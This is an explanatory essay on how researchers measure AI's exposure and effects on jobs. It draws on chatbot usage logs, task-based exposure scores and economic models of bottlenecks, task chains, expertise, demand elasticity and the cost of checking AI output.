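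Workers can also help with the rating. Murugan and colleagues used occupational scores from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Its researchers asked 1,640 people to judge how far AI could automate 2,861 tasks, had experts review the answers, and trained a model on them to score nearly 30,000 tasks. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) used several models and prompts as raters, then applied the ratings to the tasks that each worker in a survey reported doing. Two people with the same job title can therefore have different scores, which isn't possible with the American scores.

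In their first paper, Mouchel and colleagues proposed that any AI-generated score should rest on outside evidence about what AI can do, include reasoning that others can inspect, and be updated by regular re-rating. Human and AI judges had preferred the evidence-based labels in more than 72 percent of cases where the evidence changed the label. In November the researchers declined to count similar comparisons as evidence because those comparisons used curated sets of tasks. They now suggest that people with experience in each occupation label a random sample of disputed tasks.

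A scheduled program updates their November index. It adds new documents, rates a task again only if its most relevant passages have changed, and keeps each dated release so that researchers can compare versions. These updates would keep researchers from reusing a 2026 score unchanged in 2029, but they can't determine how much credit to give for software that hasn't been built. Mouchel and colleagues therefore want every index to report its main figures with several different amounts of credit.

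All of these remedies still depend on someone's opinion of what AI could do. Lund and colleagues have since added adoption and usage data, which record what people actually do with AI, to their list of ways to improve on the 2023 scores.

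## Records of what people use AI for

Companies that run AI chatbots can match their records of conversations to tasks in O\*NET and count how often people ask for help with each one. The counts leave out everyone who doesn't use the company's chatbot, and the company that publishes them also sells the chatbot. Outside researchers see only totals, because the conversations are private. The main studies come from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

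### How a conversation becomes a task

AI models match conversations to O\*NET tasks, so nobody has to read private conversations. Anthropic's software turns each conversation and each task description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then assigns the conversation to the task with the closest numbers (Yin and Ogut, 2026, *Who Uses AI?*). The results form the Anthropic Economic Index, which begins with data from January 2025. Anthropic last updated it on 26 June 2026.

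In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft took conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024 and matched them to O\*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", which many occupations share. They thought single tasks were too narrow, because about 30 occupations have their own programming tasks in O\*NET and a conversation about code rarely shows which occupation the user belongs to. They labelled each conversation twice, once for what the user wanted to do and once for what the AI did. For example, when someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, and the AI is training someone to use it. In 40 percent of conversations, the two sets of labels had no activity in common.

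Many of these conversations had nothing to do with work. Someone who asks for a recipe may be a chef planning a menu or a parent cooking dinner, and the Bing data include both. Microsoft's newer study, *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), largely avoids this problem because it covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into the company's office software. The researchers estimate that 82 to 89 percent of Copilot use is for work, compared with 27 percent for ChatGPT. They matched 105,000 conversations from February 2026 to the same 332 activities. Recording information made up a smaller share of Copilot use than of work across the labour market, and nearly half of consultants' work activities didn't appear in the conversations.

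OpenAI has data on users' jobs, which the other two mostly lack. People who join a ChatGPT business account can state their department and role. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, used this information to study more than 800,000 work messages from eight groups of workers, including engineers, marketers and lawyers. They classed 61.5 percent of the messages as generic work that many occupations share, such as writing emails. A further 21.8 percent concerned tasks from the user's own occupation, and 16.8 percent concerned tasks from a different one. Of the messages that weren't generic, 43.5 percent concerned tasks from a different occupation.

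An index that infers the worker's occupation from the task can misclassify people who use AI for work outside their own occupation. If a salesperson uses AI to analyse customer data, the index may count the conversation as an analyst's. Some of this crossover may also be old work that O\*NET never listed for the occupation, since many marketers could edit a web page before ChatGPT.

The matching also gives too much weight to generic tasks. According to Yin and Ogut, more than 15 percent of chats in OpenAI's data are matched to the task "Edit written materials or documents", but only 1.6 percent of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists it. Most office workers edit documents, but O\*NET doesn't mention it. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) instead asked a representative sample of American workers which of their tasks they use AI for. The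 top 5 percent of tasks accounted for 19 percent of AI use in the survey, compared with 57 percent in chat data. AI use is therefore probably much less concentrated in a few tasks than the logs suggest, although the survey relies on people's memory and has few respondents in each occupation.

### How much use counts

A task that appears once in a million conversations is hardly evidence that AI is changing a job, so researchers count a task only if its share of use passes a threshold. Tomlinson and colleagues find that almost no American workers have half of their work covered when an activity must make up 1 percent of all chat activity to count, but almost all do when the threshold is 0.01 percent. They therefore use their data only to compare occupations, whose ranking hardly changes with the threshold.

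The same caution applies to Anthropic's best-known figure, that by November 2025 people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 percent of jobs, up from 36 percent in January 2025. The newer figure pools all the samples, so a task that people tried once and gave up on still counts. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (2026), in a column on the survey by Bick and colleagues, reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI in each of more than 80 percent of occupations and for each of more than 40 percent of tasks. At least half of workers use it in only 40 percent of occupations and for fewer than 3 percent of tasks. Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow".

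### Difficulty, as Claude judges it

In Anthropic's logs, Claude appears to succeed about as often on tasks that need a lot of education as on those that need little. Anthropic (2026) had Claude assess one million conversations from November 2025, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each one, it estimated how many years of schooling a person would need to understand the request and how long the task would take without AI, and judged whether Claude had completed the task. By these estimates, Claude succeeded on 66 percent of college-level tasks and 70 percent of tasks that need less than a high school education, and it sped up college-level tasks twelvefold and high-school-level tasks ninefold.

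Claude is grading its own work here. AI graders accepted between 3 and 98 percent of the MIT survey's answers, so the absolute level of these success rates means little. The four-point gap is more trustworthy only if Claude grades easy and hard work equally strictly, which it may not, because mistakes in college-level work are often harder to spot.

Tomlinson and colleagues checked a similar measure against the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that Copilot users can give. The correlation between a thumbs-up and an AI model's judgement that the task was complete was only 0.28 for single conversations, but about 0.8 when they averaged over all conversations about the same activity. An AI's grades may therefore be a fair guide for broad kinds of work, though few users give ratings, and those who do may not be typical.

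Usage logs cover only the tasks people choose to bring to Claude. On METR's fixed set of software tasks, Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about two hours. In Anthropic's logs, the same success rate corresponds to tasks of 3.5 hours in business traffic and about 19 hours in consumer chats. Anthropic says the times are longer in its logs because users split long tasks into steps and correct Claude along the way, and because they bring tasks they expect to work. If people stop asking for things that failed, the success rate in the logs will overstate how well AI does across all tasks.

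Anthropic (2026) found in its March report that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had success rates about 5 percentage points higher than newer users, and about 3 points higher on the same kinds of task. That difference is similar to the difference in success rates between college-level work and the simplest requests. Longer-term users may do better because they have had more practice, or because people who got poor results had already left.

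The larger speed-up on harder tasks adds little to the share of time saved. An hour's work takes 6.7 minutes at nine times the speed and 5 minutes at twelve times, so the saving rises only from 89 to 92 percent. If a failed attempt saves nothing, success rates of 70 percent on the easier tasks and 66 percent on the harder ones reduce both savings to a little over 60 percent. Anthropic concludes that harder tasks still gain more after allowing for failures. This is true of the speed-up, and of the minutes saved if harder tasks take longer, but not, on this calculation, of the share of time saved.

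### Use and pay

People use Claude for work that is better paid than average. Anthropic matches each conversation to a task and assigns it the average hourly wage of the American workers who do that task. The average for consumer conversations fell from $49.30 in November 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026, which is still above the national average wage. Over the same period, the ten most common tasks fell from 24 to 19 percent of conversations.

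Anthropic sees the fall in the average wage assigned to conversations as the usual course of adoption, in which programmers come first and everyone else follows. But the fall is weak evidence that low-paid workers have started using Claude. The average fell mainly because people asked more simple questions about things like sport and the weather, and because programmers moved from the chat window to Claude Code, whose traffic Anthropic counts separately. The method assigns a wage even to a request for a football score, which is not low-paid work. Personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent of conversations.

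Anthropic's June 2026 release has a better measure, because it covers only work conversations. In that data, conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as much computing, measured in units of text, as those matched to the lowest-paid third. Users in the best-paid group also sent 1.53 times as many messages per conversation, which suggests that they kept working on the task themselves. There are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks used about a twentieth as much text.

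Microsoft's data from 2024 show almost no link with pay. Tomlinson and colleagues gave each occupation an "AI applicability score", which is roughly

coverage × completion rate × scope

where coverage is the share of the occupation's work that appears often enough in the logs, completion is how often the AI finishes the job, and scope is how often it can help with at least a moderate part of the activity. Interpreters and translators came first, with 0.98 × 0.88 × 0.57, or 0.49. Across occupations, weighted by the number of workers, the correlation between this score and pay was 0.07.

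Exposure ratings rise more clearly with pay than Tomlinson and colleagues' score does, partly because most earlier studies gave every occupation equal weight. When Tomlinson and colleagues did the same, the correlation between their score and pay rose to between 0.17 and 0.21. Weighting occupations by employment lowers the correlation because sales and office jobs, which employ over 31 million people, score high but pay modestly. The score agrees well with the 2023 human ratings of what a chatbot can speed up, with a correlation of 0.73.

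Broad activities also produce some odd results. Passenger attendants rank third of all occupations because both they and chatbots "provide information to customers". Legal work scores only 0.13, just above healthcare. Some specialised occupations score low because few people do their activities, so those activities seldom reach the minimum share of chats, even where AI could do them well.

### How Anthropic measures observed exposure

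*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combines Claude's usage records with the 2023 ratings into a measure of displacement risk called "observed exposure". A task counts only if it was rated feasible in 2023 (any class but E0) and people used Claude for it at work often enough. Automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. Anthropic treats a conversation as automated when the user hands over a task with little further involvement. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

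The paralegal with a forty-hour week shows how this works. The ratings and records of use in the table are invented.

| Task | Hours | Rated feasible in 2023? | Use of Claude | Weight | Hours counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising records | 10 | Yes | Frequent, automated | 1 | 10 |
| Drafting documents | 10 | Yes | Frequent, augmentation | 0.5 | 5 |
| Legal research | 6 | Yes | Too rare to count | 0 | 0 |
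| Filing, exhibits and calendars | 8 | No | Frequent, automated | 0 | 0 |
| Meetings | 6 | No | None | 0 | 0 |

In this example, observed exposure is 15 of 40 hours, or 37.5 percent, and the feasible share is 65 percent under the 2023 ratings. Observed exposure excludes the eight hours of filing and calendar work, although people use Claude constantly for it, because a rater in 2023 thought the work infeasible. Including those hours would raise the score to 57.5 percent.

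An occupation's observed exposure can therefore never exceed the share of its time spent on tasks rated feasible in 2023. Some agreement between the two measures is built in, so it is not independent evidence that the ratings were right. Excluding the other tasks removes little for now, since nearly all Claude use falls on tasks rated feasible. The exclusion will matter more as AI improves, because unexpected new uses are most likely to appear among the excluded tasks. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that they made judgement calls at every step, but report that other reasonable choices rank jobs in nearly the same order.

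Computer programmers have the highest measured exposure, with 75 percent of their work covered, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers have 67 percent covered. Thirty percent of workers score zero, including cooks, bartenders, dishwashers and motorcycle mechanics. In computing jobs as a whole, Claude covers only 33 percent of the work, compared with 94 percent that is rated feasible.

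Workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47 percent more than those with zero exposure. They were 16 percentage points more likely to be women, and 17.4 percent of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed group. This mostly compares desk workers with people who cook, clean and repair things, so it doesn't show that exposure rises with pay among desk jobs. Customer service and data entry, two of the three most exposed occupations, are not especially well paid.

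In a 2026 Anthropic survey of about 9,700 Claude users, respondents reported that AI could do more of their work than observed exposure suggests. They may know of uses that don't appear in the logs, but they are also unusually keen users. About 30 percent worked in computing, and only 12 percent were women.

### Whose conversations are in the logs

Computing jobs make up 3.4 percent of American employment, but Yin and Ogut report that they account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of business traffic. Food preparation jobs make up 8.8 percent of employment and 0.7 percent of conversations. A score built from these logs therefore reflects both how useful AI is for an occupation's tasks and how many people in that occupation use Claude.

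Yin and Ogut built ten exposure scores from different releases of the Anthropic and Microsoft data to test how much the choice of data matters. With each score, they ran the same comparison of employment before and after ChatGPT's release, using census survey records covering 13.1 million person-years. Estimated employment fell in more exposed occupations with all ten scores, but the largest estimated fall was 1.9 times the smallest. With the consumer data alone, the estimated fall grew from 0.12 percentage points using Anthropic's first release to 0.22 using its fifth, though only the conversations had changed.

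They then recalculated observed exposure, once using only consumer conversations and once using only business traffic. In all three releases that allow the comparison, the consumer version showed a statistically significant fall in employment, while the business version showed a rise that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Two of the ten main scores were also based on business traffic but showed a fall, so the reversal seems to depend on how the score combines usage with the 2023 ratings.

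Yin and Ogut attribute the reversal to differences between the people who use each service, since the model and the labelling method are the same. The two services also record work differently, because Claude Code splits one programming job into many small requests and Anthropic labels each as a separate task. An afternoon of programming can therefore take up more of the business log than a week of legal work.

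Yin and Ogut also corrected the scores for the mix of users. They divided each occupation's share of conversations by its share of employment, then divided the exposure score by this ratio, which is about 9.4 for computing and 0.08 for food preparation. With observed exposure, the correction cut the estimated fall in employment by 93 percent, from 0.139 to 0.010 percentage points, and the result was no longer statistically significant. With Copilot, whose users are more like the whole workforce, it cut the estimate by 42 percent, from 0.191 to 0.110 percentage points, and the result remained significant.

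This correction may go too far. Programmers may appear so often in the logs partly because AI helps them a lot, in which case dividing by 9.4 removes real exposure along with the bias. In a separate survey, workers in the occupations that appear most in the logs also reported more AI use at work, though the correlations were only 0.25 to 0.39. After the correction, cashiers rank among the most exposed workers, which is hard to believe of a technology that mainly reads and writes. Yin and Ogut treat the original and corrected estimates as the ends of a range from 0.01 to 0.14 points. For six of the ten scores, employment in exposed occupations was already following a different trend before 2022, so even this range may not measure AI's effect.

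Reweighting occupations also can't correct for which parts of their jobs people use AI for. Data analysis made up 33.7 percent of the 207,049 Claude research sessions in an Anthropic study, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. The surveyed scientists ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis.

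The choice of weights would change who gets help. Yin and Ogut found that if a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund were divided using a ranking based on Claude use, 39 percent of the money would go to occupations that a workforce-weighted ranking doesn't identify as exposed. People whose occupations rarely appear in the logs would lose out, even if the reason is that they can't get access to AI.

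### Why logs show help better than replacement

A usage log includes only people who use AI. Suppose five paralegals each send Claude 20 requests a week. One leaves, the firm doesn't fill the vacancy, and the other four now send 25 requests each. The log shows 100 requests a week before and after, so it records AI helping paralegals but not the lost job.

In usage logs, AI replacing one worker can also look like AI helping another. When a salesperson uses ChatGPT to analyse data that a colleague used to handle, the log shows the salesperson doing more, but not whether the colleague has moved on to harder problems or lost work. Chin and Richmond therefore warn that their results don't estimate which occupations will gain or lose jobs, and they expect specialists to remain important for judgement and review.

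Business traffic comes closest to showing AI replacing human work, because companies' own programs send many of the requests. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that office and administrative tasks rose by 3 percentage points to 13 percent of this traffic between August and November 2025. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues suggest that businesses are increasingly automating routine work such as managing email and processing documents. But a record of an automated reply to a billing question doesn't show whether a person used to write such replies, or whether the customer would otherwise have received no reply.

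Whether a task is labeled "automated" depends partly on the software used. In Anthropic's June data, a typical chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of messages, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one took a single instruction. A writer who switches from chat to Claude Code is therefore counted under automation instead of augmentation, even though their job is the same. To find out whether anyone lost work, researchers would need to link a firm's AI use to its hiring and payroll, and the published logs don't include that information.

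## How exposed tasks can mean fewer, more or different jobs

The simplest guess is that employment in a job falls in proportion to the job's exposure to AI, so a firm needs 40 percent fewer people once AI can do 40 percent of the tasks. This assumes that the tasks don't affect each other, that the rest of the job needs the same skills, that customers buy no more than before, and that nobody has to check the AI's work. Researchers have studied what happens when each of these assumptions fails.

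### Bottlenecks

Some work is worth little unless every part is done well. A legal brief with excellent research is useless if it misses the court's deadline. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modelled such work by multiplying the qualities of its tasks instead of adding them. He named the model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this model to AI in *O-Ring Automation*. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which they call the "focus" mechanism. Imas works through the algebra in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* Suppose a worker divides a forty-hour week equally among four tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. If ten hours of work gives a quality of 1, output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1, or 1. If a machine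 then does one task at a quality of 1, the worker can spend 13.3 hours on each of the other three. Their quality rises to 1.33 and output rises to 1.33³, or about 2.4.

The machine doesn't even have to match the worker. With *n* tasks, of which a machine does *k*, output rises if

machine's quality / worker's original quality > ((*n* − *k*) / *n*)^((*n* − *k*) / *k*)

When a machine takes over one task in four, the right-hand side is 0.42, so output rises even if the machine does that task only half as well as the worker did. The worker becomes more productive and may earn more, even though an exposure index would score the job at 25 percent, which looks like a loss. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way.

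The gain depends on how much the remaining tasks improve with extra time. A paralegal who spends twice as long with a client probably doesn't serve the client twice as well. If quality rose only with the square root of time, output in the example would rise to about 1.5 instead of 2.4.

Radiology is the usual example of an exposed job that has survived. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because software would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet demand for radiologists has grown. Radiologists also compare scans with patients' histories, decide how urgent a case is and sign the report, so reading scans faster may make the rest of their work more valuable. But an ageing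 population needs more scans anyway, which could explain much of the growth.

A job with few tasks is less protected from automation. Imas imagines a company that could automate one task for $10 million. If that is the last task that needs a person, the company saves the whole wage, but if 19 others remain, it still has to employ somebody. By this reasoning, long-haul truck drivers are at more risk than management consultants, although consultants have much higher exposure scores. However, those scores measure exposure to language models, while the threat to truck drivers comes from self-driving vehicles.

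### Chains of steps

The order of tasks can matter as much as their number. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or ask AI to do it and check the answer, trying again until it is right. If AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last one. The expected human time for such a chain is

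*V* / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)

where *V* is the time needed to prompt the AI and check the final step, and each *p* is the chance that AI gets a step right. A longer chain fails more often but needs only one check per attempt.

Demirer and colleagues give an example with two easy steps and two hard ones. An easy step takes 8 minutes by hand (the choice of minutes is arbitrary). Checking AI's attempt takes 6 minutes, and AI succeeds 70 percent of the time, so using AI for one easy step takes 6 / 0.7, or 8.6 minutes on average, which is slower than doing it by hand. A hard step takes 6 minutes by hand and 11.7 with AI.

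| Order of the steps | Cheapest way to do the work | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, hard, easy, hard | The person does all four | 28 minutes |
| Easy, easy, hard, hard | AI does both easy steps and the person checks once | 24.2 minutes |

The two jobs have identical steps, so they would get the same exposure score, but AI is useful in only one of them. With these figures, AI becomes worth using for the easy steps at a 61 percent success rate if those steps are next to each other and 75 percent if they are apart. An improvement from 62 to 74 percent would change nothing in the first job. This could explain why firms sometimes see little benefit from a better model and then reorganise a whole process at once.

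Demirer and colleagues combined Anthropic's usage data and the 2023 exposure ratings with the order in which people do their tasks. Tasks done with AI were next to each other in that order more often than expected by chance. Among jobs with the same share of exposed tasks, people used AI for fewer tasks when the exposed ones were scattered through the sequence. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so a language model supplied it, but the results also held for business processes that practitioners had put in order. The data don't show whether one request covered several steps, and people may use AI for neighbouring tasks simply because they already have the relevant files open.

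The model also assumes that checking the last step catches any earlier mistake. But a check can miss mistakes, as when consultants accepted GPT-4's persuasive but wrong recommendation. If that happens, long chains are less attractive than the formula implies.

Using job records from 2010 to 2023, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* that it matters how exposure is spread across tasks. When an occupation's average exposure to its employer's AI was one standard deviation higher, its share of the firm's jobs fell by about 14.5 percent over five years. When the exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, the share rose by about 7.5 percent, probably because workers could move their effort to other tasks. Most of the AI in the study was older than ChatGPT.

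### Which skills the job still needs

Automation also changes who can do the rest of the job. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, assume that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks. If software takes over the simple tasks, the job becomes harder on average, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If software takes over the expert tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls.

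Their main example is two kinds of clerk whose work computers took over in large part. The pay figures allow for inflation.

| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Change | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

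Accounting software took over filing and arithmetic and left clerks with the difficult reconciliations. Stock systems and handheld scanners took over tracking and pricing, which had needed training, and left workers with counting and shelving.

Autor and Thompson then tested the theory on 303 occupations. They compared task descriptions in a 1977 government directory with those in O\*NET in 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. File clerks, for example, no longer operated keypunch machines. They measured expertise by vocabulary, assuming that a task needs specialised knowledge if its description uses rare words that belong to one field, such as "conduit". When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18 percent, and its employment tended to fall. Occupations that gained tasks tended to grow in both pay and employment, however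 difficult the new tasks were.

The vocabulary measure is crude. Managers score low because their task descriptions contain vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because fewer clerks, working faster, could meet all the demand for bookkeeping. That alone would not raise pay, though average pay could also have risen because less skilled clerks left. Similarly, growth in warehousing would explain the increase in inventory clerks but not their lower pay. The expertise model explains the changes in both employment and pay, which is a point in its favour, but a rise in an occupation's average pay does not help the people who lost their jobs in it.

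Suppose AI takes over ten hours of a paralegal's 40-hour week. Exposure is 25 percent whichever tasks fill those hours, but the effect on jobs and pay depends on the tasks. If AI takes over routine summaries, the remaining job is more demanding, and the firm may want fewer, better-paid paralegals. If it takes over legal drafting and leaves filing and calendars, more people could do the job and its pay would probably fall.

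*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes how AI can affect workers in the same occupation differently. When AI takes over routine coding, senior programmers lose a minor part of their expertise, while junior programmers lose the skill that got them hired. The model predicts lower pay for juniors but possibly more of them, as people with less training enter. Payroll data can test this prediction, which would fail if AI also did the simpler work that those entrants could have done.

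### How much more customers buy

Whether higher productivity leads to fewer jobs depends largely on how much more people buy when prices fall. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1 percent fall in price raises the quantity sold by about 2 percent.

Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of a product by 25 percent. If the price also falls by 25 percent and the elasticity *e* is the same at every price, labour use is multiplied by 0.75^(1 − *e*). The table also shows what happens if labour is 60 percent of the cost, so the price falls by 15 percent, and if the firm doesn't cut its price at all.

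| Elasticity of demand | Price falls 25% | Price falls 15% | Price unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −13% | −19% | −25% |
| 1 | No change | −12% | −25% |
| 2 | +33% | +4% | −25% |

The familiar result in the first column, that jobs grow whenever the elasticity is above 1, requires labour to be the only cost, AI to be free, and competition to force the firm to pass on all its savings. Wages, quality, customers' incomes and the prices of rival products also have to stay the same. If labour is 60 percent of the cost, jobs grow only when the elasticity exceeds about 1.8.

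When workers account for a small share of the cost of what customers buy, demand must respond more strongly to price to keep them all employed. In the earlier example, AI saved a firm 15 percent of its paralegals' hours, and the firm needed about 18 percent more cases to keep them all busy. If paralegals make up a fifth of the firm's costs, the saving lowers its prices by only 3 percent, and demand would need an elasticity above 5 to bring in that many cases. Lower prices alone are therefore unlikely to keep all the paralegals employed. Faster service might bring in enough cases, and so might AI that also cuts the cost of the lawyers.

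### The cost of checking

AI may not be worth using for a task even if it can do it. Chawla, Singh and colleagues argue in *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains* that AI will remain more useful for some tasks than others even if it becomes equally capable at all of them, because mistakes differ in how much harm they do and how easily people catch them.

The time that AI saves on a task is roughly

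*H* − *R* − (1 − *p*) × (*c* × *H* + (1 − *c*) × *L*)

where *H* and *R* are again the times to do the task by hand and to review AI's version, *p* is the chance that AI is right, *c* the chance that the review catches a mistake, and *L* the cost of a mistake that gets through. A person redoes the work after catching a mistake.

In this example, a letter and a firewall rule each take an hour to write by hand and ten minutes to check. The other figures are invented. A reviewer catches nine in ten mistakes in the letter but only half of those in the firewall rule. A caught mistake means redoing the task by hand, while a missed one adds half an hour of work for the letter and 100 hours of repairs for the rule. If AI is right 90 percent of the time on both tasks, it saves an average of 44 minutes on the letter and loses more than four hours on the rule. At 99 percent, it saves 49 minutes on the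 letter and 20 on the rule.

Better models would therefore reduce this kind of unevenness, and Chawla and colleagues accept that ordinary errors may decline. Their argument depends on attackers, who look for inputs that cause errors. If attackers could corrupt 5 percent of the firewall rules, using AI would lose more than 100 minutes per rule, even if it made no other errors. More capable models may also do more damage when someone misuses them.

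Chawla and colleagues had six AI models rate 609 O\*NET tasks in 27 computer occupations from 0 to 5 on the savings left after an expert checks the work and on the added risk of harm. Savings scores ranged from 2.70 to 4.13 across occupations, and risk scores from 1.50 to 4.16. Health informatics specialists and document management specialists had almost equal savings scores (3.71 and 3.74) but different risk scores (3.58 and 2.69). Only one of the 74 high-risk tasks also had high savings.

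Six human experts checked some of the ratings and largely agreed with them. But the two scales have no common unit, so a risk rating of 4 and a saving rating of 3 don't mean that using AI does more harm than good. The ratings were also made at one time, so they can't show that risk persists as models improve. The claim that it will persist depends on the argument about attackers, which is convincing for computer security but weaker for a paralegal's summaries.

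When AI's work is hard to check, employers still need experts, though not necessarily as many. One engineer may be able to check rules that three used to write.

### OpenAI's jobs framework

OpenAI has tried to combine several of these ideas in *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), which sorts more than 900 occupations into four groups. Occupations where AI can't do a large share of the work are classed as facing "less immediate change". If AI can do a large share and cheaper output would bring in enough new demand, the job "grows with AI". The remaining jobs "reorganise", possibly with fewer workers, if they have "human necessity", meaning that the law, a personal relationship or physical work requires a person. Those without it are at higher risk of automation.

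| Group | Share of US jobs | Work rated exposed | Work with matching ChatGPT use | Use as a share of exposed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 26% |
| Reorganise | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 22% |
| Grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 31% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 23% |

The classification improves on exposure alone because it can put two equally exposed jobs in different groups for a stated reason. Accountants and bookkeeping clerks show why this is useful. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* cites a 2013 study that gave accountants and auditors a 94 percent chance of automation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects 5 percent more accountants and auditors by 2034, and 6 percent fewer bookkeeping clerks. An accountant interprets the law for a particular client, signs the audit and is liable for it, whereas a clerk's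 entries are easier to separate from the person who makes them.

The method's inputs are much weaker than the idea behind it. The exposure ratings date from 2023 and count tasks as fully exposed even if they need extra software. The demand elasticities come from GPT-5.4, which estimated how much more people would buy if an occupation's output became 10 percent cheaper. Richmond describes these estimates as broadly in line with published research, but they put teachers between 0.3 and 0.45, and the published figure cited for Wisconsin is 0.72. When the elasticity is near 1, even a smaller error can turn a predicted job loss into a gain. In the example with a 25 percent fall in price, an elasticity of 0.9 cuts jobs by 3 percent and one of 1.1 adds 3 percent. The method also treats every occupation as if it sold its own product, although clients buy a whole legal service rather than a paralegal's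 share of it.

A GPT-5.4 model also judged whether a human is necessary. The strict version of this measure that Richmond uses leaves out customers' preference for dealing with a person, which could protect some customer service jobs. It does count legal rules, such as the requirement in most places that a person certify a court transcript, though legislatures can change them.

Richmond presents ChatGPT usage as a check on the framework because people use it about three times as much for the work of the highest-risk jobs as for the work of jobs facing less change. But the table shows nearly equal use in the highest-risk jobs and the jobs expected to grow, and use as a share of exposed work is highest in the jobs expected to grow. The usage data therefore confirm that people use AI more where the 2023 ratings indicated it could help, but they are little evidence of whether demand or human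 necessity will protect workers. Unemployment doesn't yet fit the framework either, since it has risen most where Richmond expects the least change.

Richmond says the groups are not forecasts of job losses and acknowledges that the framework doesn't account for where a job's bottlenecks are. The framework also leaves out pay, so it can't distinguish a job that becomes more expert from one that becomes easier to enter.

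### Why exposure may still predict displacement

These mechanisms protect workers only while some of the work still needs them, and continued progress could remove that need. This can happen even in the O-ring model. Suppose machines now do three of the earlier worker's four tasks, and the worker spends the whole week on the remaining one, at a quality of 4. The table shows output as the machines improve, ignoring their cost.

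| Machine's quality on each task | Output with the worker | Output without the worker | What the worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

The worker's contribution rises ninefold and then disappears. Real output would not grow so much, but the contribution would still rise before it disappeared. Rising pay in an exposed job is therefore weak evidence that the job is safe, because pay could rise until shortly before a machine can do the last task. Gans accepts in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is credible, since the employer then has an alternative to the worker.

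Teams of people and computers beat computers alone at chess and Go for a short time. Autor and Thompson suspect customer service may be following the same pattern.

Exposure scores can understate displacement when AI does a chain of steps. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, improving AI at a step or its neighbours never moves a step back to a person if costs and the rest of the workflow stay the same. AI can even take over steps that people do better. In one of their examples, AI succeeds only 30 percent of the time on the middle of three steps, and a person would do that step faster. But assigning each step to whichever does it better takes 35.4 minutes of human time, while having AI do all three and checking once takes 15.6. An exposure score would count the middle step as safe, even though the workflow that takes less human time gives it to AI.

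Demand also has to grow by much more to preserve jobs as AI does more of the work. If AI cuts labour per unit by 90 percent, customers have to buy ten times as much to keep employment steady. If prices also fall by 90 percent and the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, labour use drops by 68 percent. Even where demand responds strongly at first, it has limits, because people can read only so many reports and need only so many tax returns.

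*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) describes the same reversal for a whole economy as it moves towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any work a person can. At first automation makes the economy more productive and wages rise. If too few tasks remain that machines can't do, wages eventually collapse. New kinds of work could delay this. Autor and Thompson note that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialities that didn't exist in 1940. But the people who get new work usually aren't the ones who lost the old work, and AI that learns quickly may be able to do much of the new work too.

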